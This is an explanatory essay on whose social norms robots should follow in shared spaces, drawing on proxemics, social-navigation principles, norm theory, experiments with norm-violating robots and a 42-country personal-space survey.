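# Whose social norms should robots follow in shared spaces?

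## What does it mean for a robot to act appropriately around people?

In robotics, social appropriateness is how acceptable people find a robot's action in a given situation. A robot can finish its task without bumping into anyone and still behave in a way that people resent. Engineers increasingly train robots to predict such reactions, using ratings or recordings that people supply. But people disagree about what is acceptable, so the robot learns the standards of whoever supplied the data.

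A robot's action can be safe and successful but still inappropriate. When two people are talking in a living room, a domestic robot nearby could vacuum the floor, bring them drinks or start a conversation. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2022) simulated living-room scenes of this kind and asked people to rate what the robot might do in them. The robot can do each of these three things safely and well, but whether it should depends on the people in the room. Vacuuming may drown out their conversation. Drinks are probably welcome, unless the two people are arguing. A question from the robot might delight a bored guest but irritate the host.

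Roboticists accept that robots must do more than keep people safe. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos et al., 2023) puts human safety first among the properties of a socially aware robot, but its minimum standard also includes causing as little disturbance and discomfort as possible. It adds that when a robot and a person get in each other's way, the robot may have to compromise its own task. How much an action disturbs someone depends on the person.

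Robots now share homes, hospitals, shops and pavements with people, and some of the sharpest public arguments of 2026 are about pavements. MyJoyOnline's *'We had to get out of the way'* reports on delivery robots in cities in the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Germany. John Roberts, a Chicago resident, liked the robots until he and his family had to dodge one on a walk. He describes no collision, but having to move aside on the only strip set aside for walking "felt a little off". ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) reports that a runner filmed several robots blocking a sidewalk in September. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the British campaign group Living Streets called on 7 October for an outright ban on the robots on UK pavements, just as London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham joined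 the trials.

Most of the people in these disputes have not ordered anything from the robot. A cofounder of the delivery company Serve Robotics told Fortune (2025) that more people will walk next to a robot than will ever get a delivery from one.

### Norms, conventions and scores

A social norm is a rule that people in a group follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect them to. Waiting one's turn in a queue is an example. A convention is a norm of following one of several arrangements that would work equally well, such as walking on the right rather than the left.

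When two people walk towards each other in a corridor, each can keep to their own left or right. They get past each other if both keep left or both keep right, and collide otherwise. Neither convention is better than the other, so a newcomer (or a robot) only has to find out which one the locals use.

A doorway is harder than a corridor. *The FASA model* (Bellon, Eyssel and colleagues, 2022), a chapter on appropriateness in people and machines, discusses a couple at a hotel's revolving door. They collide if both go first and lose time if both wait. As in the corridor, two outcomes avoid the problem, but each makes a different person wait, so a norm about who goes first gives one of them a small advantage. Roberts's complaint is of this kind. He could accept either side of the pavement, but he objects to being the one who gives way. Whose habit the robot learns matters a good deal for a rule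 about who yields, but hardly matters for a convention such as which side to walk on, as long as the robot learns the local one.

To build judgments of appropriateness into a robot, engineers usually turn them into numbers. An appropriateness score is a measure of how acceptable people find a robot's action in a given scene, or how acceptable a model predicts they would find it. Researchers pay or ask people, called annotators, to rate scenes or label training data for a model. Tjomsland and colleagues used a scale from 1 ("very inappropriate") to 5 ("very appropriate").

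A score also applies to a particular robot, because people's reactions can depend on its embodiment. Embodiment is a robot's physical form, including its size, shape and way of moving. A flat robot vacuum and a chest-high cabinet on wheels could follow the same path at the same speed and get quite different reactions. Singamaneni and colleagues sort robots by type partly because some norms apply to all robots, while others apply only to certain types, such as wheeled robots or drones.

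What people expect of a robot and what it ought to do are separate questions. Researchers can answer the first with surveys, experiments and observation, at least for the people they reach, but the answer doesn't settle the second. If most people in a neighbourhood expected wheelchair users to back up for delivery robots, that would still be a bad reason to build the robots that way. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, reports particular safety concerns about pavement robots for older people and people with disabilities. A robot should also sometimes go against people's wishes, for example by interrupting a conversation that nobody wants interrupted if the kitchen is on fire.

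Public arguments often mix the question of what people expect from robots with the question of what they ought to accept. According to Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, roughly 500 people answered an online survey in one Chicago ward, and nearly 83 per cent strongly disagreed with letting the robots expand there. The survey is evidence of what residents expect, though only those who chose to answer. Starship Technologies, which supplies delivery robots in Sheffield, told MyJoyOnline that its machines are perfectly safe and that perceptions need to change. The claim that perceptions need to change is about what people ought to accept, so a poll of their current feelings could not confirm or refute it.

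### Distance and the space between speakers

The best-known figures about what people expect concern distance. Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from one another and what those distances mean. The American anthropologist Edward T. Hall founded the field. Hall (1966), in *The hidden dimension*, gave an early chapter to the way animals regulate distance. His most famous contribution is a set of four zones around a person:

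| Zone | Distance from the person | Typical company |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 to 18 inches (up to about 0.46 m) | Partners, children, very close friends |
| Personal | 1.5 to 4 feet (about 0.46 to 1.2 m) | Friends and wider family |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet (about 1.2 to 3.7 m) | Acquaintances |
| Public | 12 feet or more (beyond about 3.7 m) | Strangers, audiences |

The related term personal space means the area around a person that others may not enter without causing discomfort.

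These numbers are approximate. Public Words, a blog on public speaking, starts the public zone at twelve feet, as the table does, while the reference publisher EBSCO starts it at ten. More importantly, Hall was classifying distances among Americans and did not think the figures held for everyone. EBSCO quotes him as writing that humans have "no fixed distance-sensing mechanism" common to all cultures, and later researchers have measured how far cultures differ. An engineer who programs a robot with the 1.2-metre figure is therefore using an American habit from the middle of the twentieth century.

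When people are together, their arrangement also matters, as well as the robot's distance from each person. Adam Kendon studied how people arrange themselves when they stand and talk. In his account, as summarised by Tjomsland and colleagues, each person directs their attention to a patch of space called a transactional segment. When two or more people interact and their segments overlap, they make an F-formation, short for facing formation. They might stand face to face, side by side, in an L, in a semicircle or in a rectangle. The overlap is their shared working space, and outsiders should go around it.

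An example shows what Kendon adds to Hall. Suppose the two people in the living room are chatting 3 metres apart, and the robot vacuums a line exactly halfway between them. Ignoring the robot's width, it never comes closer than 1.5 metres to either person. That is well inside the social zone, where acquaintances are welcome, so a rule based only on Hall's distances would allow this route even though it cuts through the middle of the conversation. A rule based on Kendon's account would send the robot behind one of the speakers instead, which could easily take it closer to that person than the first route did.

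A robot serving drinks has to come within arm's reach to hand somebody a glass, which puts it deep in that person's personal zone and probably inside the group as well. It could not serve anyone if it always followed the rules against entering either space.

### The principles of social navigation

Rules about distances and formations therefore need a further standard for deciding when they apply. One attempt at such a standard comes from research on social navigation, which is robot movement that avoids collisions and respects the expectations of people nearby. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023), which drew on discussions among researchers at a 2022 symposium, defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets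 no worse, or even improves.

They break appropriate behaviour down into eight principles. A robot should be safe, avoid annoying or stressing people, and make it clear where it is going. It should be polite, follow social norms, and predict and accommodate what others are doing. It should take the initiative when that prevents a deadlock, for instance by inviting a person to enter a lift first, and it should fit its behaviour to the context.

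The last principle works differently from the rest. Francis and colleagues treat the first seven as extra objectives for the robot to optimise alongside its main task, and context as whatever sets their relative importance. One could write the quantity that the robot tries to keep low as

C = C_task + w₁(c)·C₁ + w₂(c)·C₂ + … + w₇(c)·C₇

where C₁ to C₇ measure how badly the robot does on each of the seven principles, and the weights w depend on the context c. Their hospital example shows the weights moving. A robot that delivers mail on a ward can afford to hang back and be courteous. A robot crash cart that is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor cannot, so the weight on politeness drops. The same goes for distance. Francis and colleagues illustrate a robot that tries to stay out of people's intimate and personal space, at 0.45 and 1.2 metres, but in a small lift those radii shrink for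 everybody.

On their account, context includes culture, individuals' abilities and histories, the shape and use of the place, the robot's task, and whether the people nearby are alone, in a group or in conversation. This largely explains why vacuuming can be fine at noon but rude at nine in the evening.

Francis and colleagues say a robot should identify and follow local norms. This works in a corridor with a single convention, but it doesn't help in a hospital where patients, visitors and nurses from several cultures expect different things of the same robot. Their definition has a similar gap, because a host's experience can improve while a guest's gets worse. They give no rule for weighing one against the other, and they don't say who should choose the weights.

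People's ratings of a robot also seem to depend on how familiar they are with robots, so a designer can't simply derive the weights from those ratings. Participants at the symposium reported that the staff who look after robots every day were the most forgiving of errors, followed by robot researchers and then users unfamiliar with robots. These reports are anecdotal, but Francis and colleagues cite studies that support them. If the pattern holds, a company that tests a robot on its own employees will get higher scores than it would from the public. Francis and colleagues ask researchers to specify the context a system is meant for, including the cultural context, so that others can judge where the findings apply. They also acknowledge that work on cultural norms in robotics still has much to do.

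### The five-factor account

Bellon, Eyssel and colleagues start from people's judgements of one another and cover any kind of action, speech included. In *The FASA model*, whose initials stand for the Five Factor Model of Social Appropriateness, they propose that these judgements depend on

- the type of action or task
- the situation
- the specifics of the individuals involved
- the relations between them
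- the standards of customary practice, meaning what is usual in a group or a society.

Their opening example is a customer who picks up their groceries and leaves the shop without paying. This looks wrong to an onlooker until they notice that no cashier is protesting and conclude that the customer owns the shop or has a tab there. The onlooker now judges the same action differently because they have changed their mind about the customer's relation to the shop and the shop's payment customs.

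A robot has to make that inference from what its sensors pick up. Bellon and colleagues separate observables, which can be measured, from indicators, which are observables that somebody has given a meaning. In their comparison, the concentration of phosphate in drinking water is just a number until people decide that it indicates water quality and set a threshold. In the living room, the volume of the two voices is an observable. Whether loud voices mean a quarrel (stay away) or a good party (bring more drinks) is an interpretation, and families differ on it. A designer or a set of training data has to supply the robot's interpretation in advance.

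The chapter also describes an older attempt to put numbers on politeness, by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They estimate how much a remark x threatens the listener's dignity or freedom of action as

Wₓ = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + Rₓ

where D is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, P stands for the power relation between them, and Rₓ is how big an imposition the culture considers x to be. Suppose the robot breaks into the conversation to offer drinks, with D and P both set at 3. In a household that thinks nothing of such interruptions, R might be 1 and the total 7. In a stricter household R might be 4 and the total 10, so the same offer needs more softening. (The numbers are invented, and it is anyone's guess what the social distance between a guest and a machine should be.) A later politeness algorithm subtracts W from the strength of the softening, with both quantities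 as a particular observer perceives them. If the result is near zero the remark counts as appropriate, and if it falls well below, as rude. With two listeners there are two observers and possibly two verdicts, and the formula has no step for combining them.

The fifth factor, customary practice, bears most directly on whose expectations count. It ranges from a volleyball team's tolerance of fifteen minutes' lateness to moral standards that are held to apply to everyone, such as the protection of dignity. Bellon and colleagues thus distinguish what a group happens to do from what people can justify ethically. They also report sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's view that no manners are neutral, because good manners are the upper class's manners and mark everyone else as lower, which implies that a robot with "standard" manners would be following upper-class norms.

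They suggest, as a possible rule of thumb, that designers should always respect ethical norms, legal norms and the norms needed to keep an interaction going, and should add the finer customs of particular groups only for particular uses. This rules out some bad designs. But a family may care a great deal about a custom that seems minor to a designer, and the rule leaves open who decides how to classify it.

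## Why should a robot follow human manners, and are they the same manners?

A robot that goes round two people talking, instead of between them, uses a few extra seconds and a little battery charge, and somebody has to decide whether that is worthwhile. The question hardly comes up among people, because a person who barged through would get a disapproving look, feel embarrassed and probably apologise. A robot feels no embarrassment and gains nothing from being liked, so its designers need some other reason to give it manners. They also have to decide whether these should be the manners people use with each other.

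### What gives a norm its force

In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms by the expectations of the people who follow them. People who know a rule prefer to follow it only if they think that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to do so and may punish or reward them (a normative expectation).

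A social norm differs from a habit because the preference for following it is conditional. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever other people do, but someone who waits in a queue while everybody else pushes in will soon stop waiting. A social norm also differs from a fashion because it carries a normative expectation. A person who ignores a fashion may look dated, but nobody thinks they have failed in a duty.

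According to Bicchieri, people may care what others expect of them because they fear punishment, feel goodwill, or accept the expectation as legitimate. A robot has none of these motives. An engineer can imitate the fear of punishment by penalizing the robot whenever its camera detects a frown, and the robot may then appear to want approval, but the engineer chose the size of the penalty and could set it to zero.

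The empirical condition is easier to build than the normative one, which has no obvious counterpart in a robot. A robot can count how many people keep left and do the same. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso note that some economic theories can explain fair behaviour solely by players' beliefs that others will be fair.

People's expectations therefore reach the robot through its makers, buyers and operators, who can lose customers or a permit. How well this works depends on how well complaints reach them. A hospital that buys a robot may hear from its nurses every day but hardly ever from visitors.

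The robot's indifference matters far less for conventions. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis treated conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people mainly want to match what the others do. By his definition, as Bicchieri quotes it, almost everyone in the group conforms to some regular pattern, expects almost everyone else to conform, and prefers that any further person conform too. They would have felt the same about some alternative pattern if that had been the usual one. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Bicchieri requires only that, once a convention is in place, each person expects the others to keep to it.

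A robot that keeps right in a keep-left corridor will meet people head-on and arrive late, so following the local convention already helps it meet its delivery target. But people also need to be able to predict what the robot will do. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) points out that most people don't understand what a robot's actions mean, so those actions do little to help people and robots coordinate. A person who drifts left in a corridor is probably making room, but a robot that does the same may be making room or about to turn into the next doorway.

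Social norms are harder than conventions because they require people to give something up. Suppose two people share an office, and each can take phone calls at the desk or in the corridor. With the payoffs Bicchieri uses for the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, they get 3 each if both go out and 1 each if both stay. If only one stays, that person gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each person gets one more point by staying, whatever the other does, so two selfish people both stay and end up worse off than if both had gone out.

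On Bicchieri's account, a norm changes the game by changing what its followers want. They now rank the outcome where both go out first, both staying second, staying alone third and going out alone last. Give these outcomes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 (any numbers in that order would do for an illustration), and let p be the chance that the other person goes out. Going out is then worth 3p on average, and staying is worth p + 2(1 − p). Going out is at least as good as staying when

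3p ≥ p + 2(1 − p), that is, when p ≥ ½.

Suppose the office also has a cleaning robot that vacuums whenever the floor is dirty. Four in five colleagues go out for their calls, but half the time the other party in the room is the robot, which never goes quiet for anyone. If people count the robot as one of the others, p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the norm collapses, even though colleagues are as considerate as before. People may discount the robot because it is a machine, but only experiments can show whether they do. This matters because a robot without manners could in principle make the people around it less considerate.

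Some rules that look like conventions are social norms. Bicchieri counts personal space among them. A society could have settled on a different distance, but once a boundary exists, people see crossing it as hostile and resent those who do. A conversation has a similar boundary. Someone who walks around the speakers instead of between them takes a detour that benefits the speakers and solves no coordination problem for the person walking.

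Her account also suggests why a robot can't learn such rules just by watching. People mostly don't do what a rule forbids, and an observer can't tell whether they held back because of the rule or because they never wanted to do it. After a month in a lobby, a robot would have seen almost nobody walk between two people talking or lie down on the carpet by the lifts. To tell whether a rule explains either case, it would need to know what people think about each. Even widespread obedience can mislead a robot about what people approve of. Bicchieri describes norms that most people privately dislike but follow because each believes the others approve.

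### Do manners matter morally?

Bicchieri's conditions explain why people comply with a norm, but not whether they ought to. Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to follow manners, and the answer affects how much a designer should sacrifice to make a robot follow them.

Philippa Foot took up etiquette in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). One of her examples is the rule that an invitation written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person. Someone who finds this silly hasn't escaped the rule, and an informal reply is still incorrect. But Foot denied that the incorrectness gives them, all by itself, a reason to write the formal one. The reason has to come from something they care about, such as not hurting the host. (She went on to suggest that moral rules may be in the same position, which is the part that caused the uproar.)

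On this view, a robot that passes between two people who are talking breaks the local code of manners, but its designer needs a further reason to do anything about it, such as the speakers losing track of their conversation or the shop's customers not coming back. If the speakers are two technicians who asked the robot to take the short way, passing between them is still incorrect under the code, but nobody has any reason to care.

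Sarah Buss argued in "Appearing Respectful" (1999) that manners matter morally because they let people see that they are respected, which is part of the respect they are owed. The gestures are roughly as arbitrary as words, and they may differ between societies, but a person who refuses to use any of them fails to acknowledge others as people. Someone who walks between two speakers without a word or a glance treats them as furniture, even if it doesn't delay them. Amy Olberding reaches a similar view in *The Wrong of Rudeness* (2019), drawing on the early Confucians, who attached great importance to ritual and everyday courtesy. She argues that small courtesies express consideration and, with practice, make people more considerate.

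A robot has no respect to show and no character to train, so it is odd to call it disrespectful. But if a company knows that its robots cut through conversations, and keeps the route because it saves four seconds a trip, it has decided that the time saved matters more than the interruptions. Buss's complaint then applies to the company. Olberding's point about practice would apply to the people in the corridor, who spend their days around a machine that never says "excuse me". Whether they become ruder to one another as a result is an empirical question, and the office example gives one way it could happen.

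Bicchieri quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel's observation that greeting an acquaintance in the street doesn't prove esteem, but failing to greet them proves a lack of it. If the same holds for machines, people will give a robot little credit for going round them and will still take offence when it doesn't.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children about acts such as hitting another child, or calling a teacher by their first name where the school forbids it. They asked whether each act would be all right if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Even young children tended to say that hitting would still be wrong, because it hurts, but that using first names would be fine without the rule. Turiel called rules like the one against hitting moral and rules like the one about first names conventional.

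A designer can apply Turiel's questions to a robot's rules by asking whether breaking a rule would be all right if everyone in the household said they didn't mind. Most people would presumably say the robot could then drive between two people who are talking, but no household can make it acceptable for the robot to drive into them. The designer could then build the rule against driving into people into every robot and let each household decide whether its robot may drive between people who are talking. Bellon and colleagues proposed a similar rule of thumb in *The FASA model*.

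People are sometimes sure that an act is wrong but can't say why. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about private acts that harm nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Some offered a reason why the act was wrong, gave it up when the interviewer reminded them of the facts, tried another, and in the end kept the verdict without a reason. A robot that drives across the front of a room where people are praying may be a similar case. It doesn't hurt or delay anyone, yet some of those present would not regard the rule against it as a house rule that somebody could simply change.

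### Appropriateness as something local

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, put less weight on whether a given rule is moral and start from how people who disagree can live together. They argue that a group's shared sense of what is appropriate prevents and settles conflicts without anyone having to agree on deeper values. They reject the idea that society rests on a common goal that everyone would endorse if they thought hard enough.

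As in the five-factor account, whether an act is appropriate depends on the situation, the people involved and their culture. Appropriateness is also arbitrary, in that an act would stop being rude if everyone stopped treating it as rude. People may still much prefer one arrangement to another. Leibo and colleagues cite wars and persecutions over matters as small as how many fingers to use in making the sign of the cross.

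One definition of a norm combines conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. A sanction is any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval, from a raised eyebrow to a car horn. Under this definition, a behaviour is a norm if people across a society, most of them strangers to each other, by convention approve of it or disapprove of its opposite.

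This definition suits a machine better than Bicchieri's does, because an actor needs no wish for approval to count as sensitive to sanctions. Its behaviour only has to shift in the right direction. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

where p is the probability that the actor does a after observing o, m is its memory, and m′ is the same memory with at least one record of somebody disapproving of a. A robot that has seen a receptionist glare at a man pushing a trolley through a group, and is then less likely to go through groups itself, meets the condition. The glare needn't have been for the robot.

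They test for sensitivity to conventions in a similar way, by changing the actor's memory so that everyone in it did something else and checking whether the actor now does that too. In their example, a person whose memories of "hello" had all been changed to "duck duck duck" would start greeting people with it. A robot with a fixed instruction to keep right fails this test. It may behave perfectly in a keep-right building, but only by luck, and it would still keep right if moved to a building where everyone keeps left.

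The mathematics also shows how much one newcomer can disrupt a group. Leibo and colleagues model the probability that a whole group carries out its joint pattern as the product of each member's probability of doing their part. If 20 people each do their part 99 per cent of the time, the whole group succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. If a robot that gets it right half the time replaces one of them, the figure drops to about 41 per cent. Leibo and colleagues' own example of a newcomer is a person who doesn't know how to move around on the London Underground.

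People can't state many of the norms that matter to a moving robot. Leibo and colleagues use conversational distance as their main example of an implicit norm, meaning one that a community can apply but not put into standard words. People largely agree about when somebody is standing too close, but when asked for the right distance, one person says a third of a metre and another holds out their hands. Implicit norms can also contradict written ones. On a road with a 65 mph sign, everyone may expect traffic to go at 75. If a hospital sign told staff to let patients into the lift first, but everyone squeezed in at once, a robot that followed the sign would wait for a long time.

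Leibo and colleagues' theory is local because it holds that a group's own norms determine what is appropriate. An owner may train a personal assistant to talk however the owner likes in private, they say, but the group's norms apply once the assistant deals with anyone else. They add that norms govern dealings between strangers, while families and friends work things out through their own history. So a family that likes its robot to drive between people who are arguing does nothing inappropriate at home, but the same setting would be wrong in a hotel lobby, whatever the hotel's owner thinks.

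A robot might not pick up the local standard just by being there. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms, but they assume that the newcomer can tell which actions are sanctions. They retell a story about the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with an Inuit group in the far north of Canada and misunderstood repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to make the warnings stronger and stronger. A robot is likely to miss more than an anthropologist does. People also have to bother to object, and many will leave that to someone else. Others may teach the wrong lesson on purpose, as a group of users did in 2016 when they trained Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to say offensive things.

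A bigger difficulty is that the theory applies to bad norms as well as good ones. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a shared sense of appropriateness can sustain harmful behaviour. If everyone in a neighbourhood expected wheelchair users to back up for delivery robots, backing up would count as appropriate under the theory. Buss's account gives grounds for objecting, because neighbours who choose their own gestures of respect must still show respect to everyone.

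### Do people hold robots to human norms?

All of this assumes that people judge robots by something like the norms they apply to each other. Experiments suggest that they partly do.

Distance is the most studied case. At the University of Hertfordshire, Michael Walters, Kheng Lee Koay and colleagues ran trials in which people chose how near to stand to a robot, or how near to let it come. On average, people chose a little over half a metre, which in Hall's scheme is the near edge of the zone for friends. When Koay and colleagues (2007) brought the same participants back over several weeks, people tended to let the robot come closer as they got used to it, so results from a single laboratory visit partly reflect how new the robot is to them. Francis and colleagues describe robot handlers as forgiving. Nurses who pass a robot all day may likewise accept a distance that still alarms a visitor,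 so no fixed distance suits both.

Other evidence supports more caution. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* describes a study that compared how people reacted when a robot or a person entered their personal space. They stepped back or adjusted their eye contact more often when the intruder was the robot. This need not contradict the Hertfordshire trials, because people may be happy to have a robot quite near them when they control the distance, but still dislike one that approaches uninvited. If so, half a metre is a poor guide for a robot that approaches strangers in a corridor, since they haven't agreed to be approached.

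Researchers have also had robots break norms. Scassellati's group at Yale had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted the player or, in the control condition, just stretched its hand. All three violations provoked strong emotional reactions, but people spoke more words to the robot only after it cheated.

*Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) summarises what sounds like the same experiment, though it calls the game a card game. It reports that people who met the cheating or insulting robot still had bad feelings afterwards, but those who met the cursing robot found it funny. Turiel would draw the line in roughly the same place, because cheating and insults wrong somebody, whereas most swearing only breaks a convention. The participants apparently applied that distinction to a machine unprompted. The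 paper adds that, between people, breaking a norm that nobody considers critical can even strengthen the feeling of belonging to a group.

In *The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants' Perception*, Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues used a competitive scavenger hunt in which a robot broke norms about what people approve of and what people usually do, for example by cheating and making loud noises. Lawrence's University of Waterloo thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, studied how such violations affect trust, discomfort, enjoyment and bodily signs of stress. Trust and enjoyment fell, and discomfort rose. In results the researchers published in 2025, people who faced the misbehaving robot also talked more, reacted more emotionally and showed more physiological stress.

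The extra talking may not mean that people like the robot more. People at Yale also talked more after the robot cheated. A company that measured how much people like its robot by how much they talk to it could conclude that cheating was a success.

These studies show that people react to a robot's misconduct as misconduct, at least in a game. They are weaker evidence about corridors, because a game has explicit rules and an opponent, and players have agreed to take part. Loud noise is the violation closest to everyday robot behaviour, but the scavenger hunt combined it with cheating, so it is hard to say how much harm the noise would have done alone. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* makes a related criticism of earlier experiments, which found that people see robots more positively when they follow social norms, but which each covered only a specific scenario.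 The paper instead surveyed researchers about what they thought held in general. Its results are expert opinion and can't replace experiments across a wider range of scenarios.

How strictly people apply human norms to a robot also seems to depend on how human it seems. *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, a report in the trade magazine IMPO, describes a study in which expressive humanoids that made mistakes in conversation lost more trust than emotionless robots and had less influence on people's decisions. People took the errors as social violations rather than technical faults. Their levels of oxytocin, a hormone often associated with affection, rose, but in this study the rise was linked to suspicion. If the finding holds for movement too, people would think a humanoid that runs into a conversation is rude, but that a flat robot vacuum doing the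 same thing has malfunctioned. A company that gives its robot a face would then have to meet stricter norms.

### Should robots have manners of their own?

A separate code for robots looks most attractive when it comes to giving way. When people meet, as at the hotel's revolving door, somebody has to put up with waiting. A robot doesn't mind waiting, so it seems that it should let everyone else go first in corridors, at doors and at lifts.

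But somebody is usually waiting for the robot, and a rule that robots always yield would leave that person out. If a robot always yields at a hospital lift, it may not get in at all during a shift change, and a patient on the fourth floor gets a late meal. The Open Roboethics initiative, a group that began at the University of British Columbia, asked people what a delivery robot should do when it and a person want the same lift. Their answers depended on how urgent the delivery was and who was waiting for the lift. They were weighing the needs of the person at the lift against those of the person waiting for the delivery, as they might for a human porter.

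There are good arguments for holding robots to different manners. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* argues that norms between people and robots are not yet well established, and that copying human ones won't guarantee peaceful encounters, given how people reacted when a robot entered their space. Human manners also rely on signals that many robots can't give. A person who squeezes past a group will catch someone's eye, turn their shoulders and murmur an apology. A delivery robot shaped like a cool box can do none of this, so if it follows the same path at the same speed, it intrudes without the signals that make the person polite. It might do better to leave more room and use a light to show where it is going to turn. Some people also hope that a separate code for robots could sidestep disagreements between human groups.

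The main argument against a separate code of manners for robots is that people would have to learn it. People entering a lobby already know how to deal with other people, but a visitor who sees a robot once a year won't have learned its signals. A manufacturer also can't establish a norm by itself. Leibo and colleagues argue that only collective action changes a norm, because it rests on a whole population's habits of approval and disapproval. A company can make all its robots flash blue before they turn, but the light won't help people and robots coordinate until enough people have come to rely on it. That could take a long time if rival companies choose different lights.

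Following human manners and having separate robot manners are more compatible than they sound, because human manners already vary with a person's role. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a child who must call an adult by title and surname, while the adult uses the child's first name. A waiter may reach into the middle of a conversation to put down a plate, and a porter with a bed can expect people in a corridor to move, but nobody thinks waiters have a separate moral code. A robot could have a similar role, with its own rules about how close it may come and who goes first, and people could still hold whoever runs it to the ordinary rules against cheating them, insulting them or treating them as objects. The Hertfordshire trials suggest that finding the right distances will require tests with robots, repeated after the novelty has worn off, because neither Hall's table of distances nor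 a first meeting predicts what people will accept.

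## How much do expectations about personal space differ between cultures and between individuals?

Hall thought culture was the main influence on how far apart people stand. He divided cultures into contact cultures, whose members stand close together and touch often, and noncontact cultures, whose members keep their distance. The division was roughly geographic, with southern Europeans, Latin Americans and Arabs in the contact group and North Americans, northern Europeans and Asians in the noncontact group. If he was right, a robot company could adapt to local norms fairly easily by shipping the same machine everywhere with two distance settings and choosing one based on the delivery address.

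Early studies tended to agree with Hall, but many of them only compared foreign and American students in the United States. Later results were mixed, especially for Asia, and researchers had not examined African countries. To fill these gaps, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 8,943 people in 42 countries in 2013 and reported the results in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017).

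### A survey in 42 countries

The participants were members of the public who were recruited through advertisements, through personal contacts and in shopping malls. They were between 17 and 88 years old, with an average age of 39. Each received a sheet showing two human figures, A and B, at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 cm. They imagined being A and marked how close B could come before a conversation stopped being comfortable if B was a stranger, an acquaintance or a person they were close to.

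The average distance people preferred to keep from strangers ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, according to The Psychologist. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) lists Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria as the next closest after Argentina, and Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda as the next farthest after Romania. The United States came 13th, at about 89 cm, and Germany 14th.

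This order fits Hall's division badly. Argentina and Peru are where he would have put them, but Austria is near the close end and Saudi Arabia is not, the opposite of what his division implies. A robot with a "contact culture" setting would, on average, stand too close to strangers in Saudi Arabia.

The ranking of countries also changes with the relationship. In countries where people kept more distance from strangers, they mostly kept more distance from acquaintances too (the country averages had a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation between strangers and close persons was only 0.38. Romanians wanted the most space from strangers but among the least from people close to them. A company that sells a household robot in Romania therefore has to know whether people treat it as a stranger or as one of the family, because a wrong guess could lead to a large error in the distance the robot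 keeps.

Sorokowska and colleagues then tested which characteristics of people and places predicted the answers. Temperature was the only characteristic of a place that did. For each extra degree in the average yearly temperature, people wanted strangers 0.82 cm closer and intimates 1.27 cm farther away. If one place is 20 degrees warmer than another, that adds up to strangers 16 cm closer and intimates 25 cm farther away. Nobody knows why, but Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that people in cold places may stand near their families partly to keep warm, or that people in hot places may keep some distance from theirs to avoid infection.

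The effects of sex and age were much smaller. Women wanted 3.7 cm more space than men did from strangers and 2.7 cm more from acquaintances. Older people wanted more space from acquaintances and intimates, by 0.08 cm for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would want 4 cm more than a 20-year-old. Most earlier studies found the opposite sex difference, with women standing closer than men. The questionnaire didn't specify B's sex, and some women may have pictured a man. More recent research mostly finds that men keep shorter distances, according to *Perceived Interpersonal Distances*, a comparison of young Taiwanese and Southeast Asians.

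Wealth, parasite prevalence, population growth and loyalty to one's own group did not reliably predict how much personal space people preferred. But the survey compared only 42 countries, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of any of these factors.

Engineers should be careful with the survey paper's overall averages of 135 cm for strangers, 92 cm for acquaintances and 32 cm for close persons. These figures match the intercepts of its statistical models, which are the distances the models predict when every other variable equals zero. If the researchers entered the variables in their ordinary units, the figures are predictions for a person aged zero in a country where the average temperature and the human development score are also zero. The figure for strangers can't be the average of the country averages. Thirteen countries averaged 89 cm or less, so even if the other 29 had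 all matched Romania's 140 cm, the average would be only 124 cm. Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, used the same data for 22 European countries and found that most averages were below 100 cm, with only Hungary and Estonia above that for acquaintances.

The study also had only 53 sites across 42 countries, so at least 31 countries had just one site, and a single town may be unlike the rest of its country. Romania's figure comes from 56 people, 48 of them women, although the surplus of women can't explain much, since the sex difference is under 4 cm.

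### What a mark on paper can show

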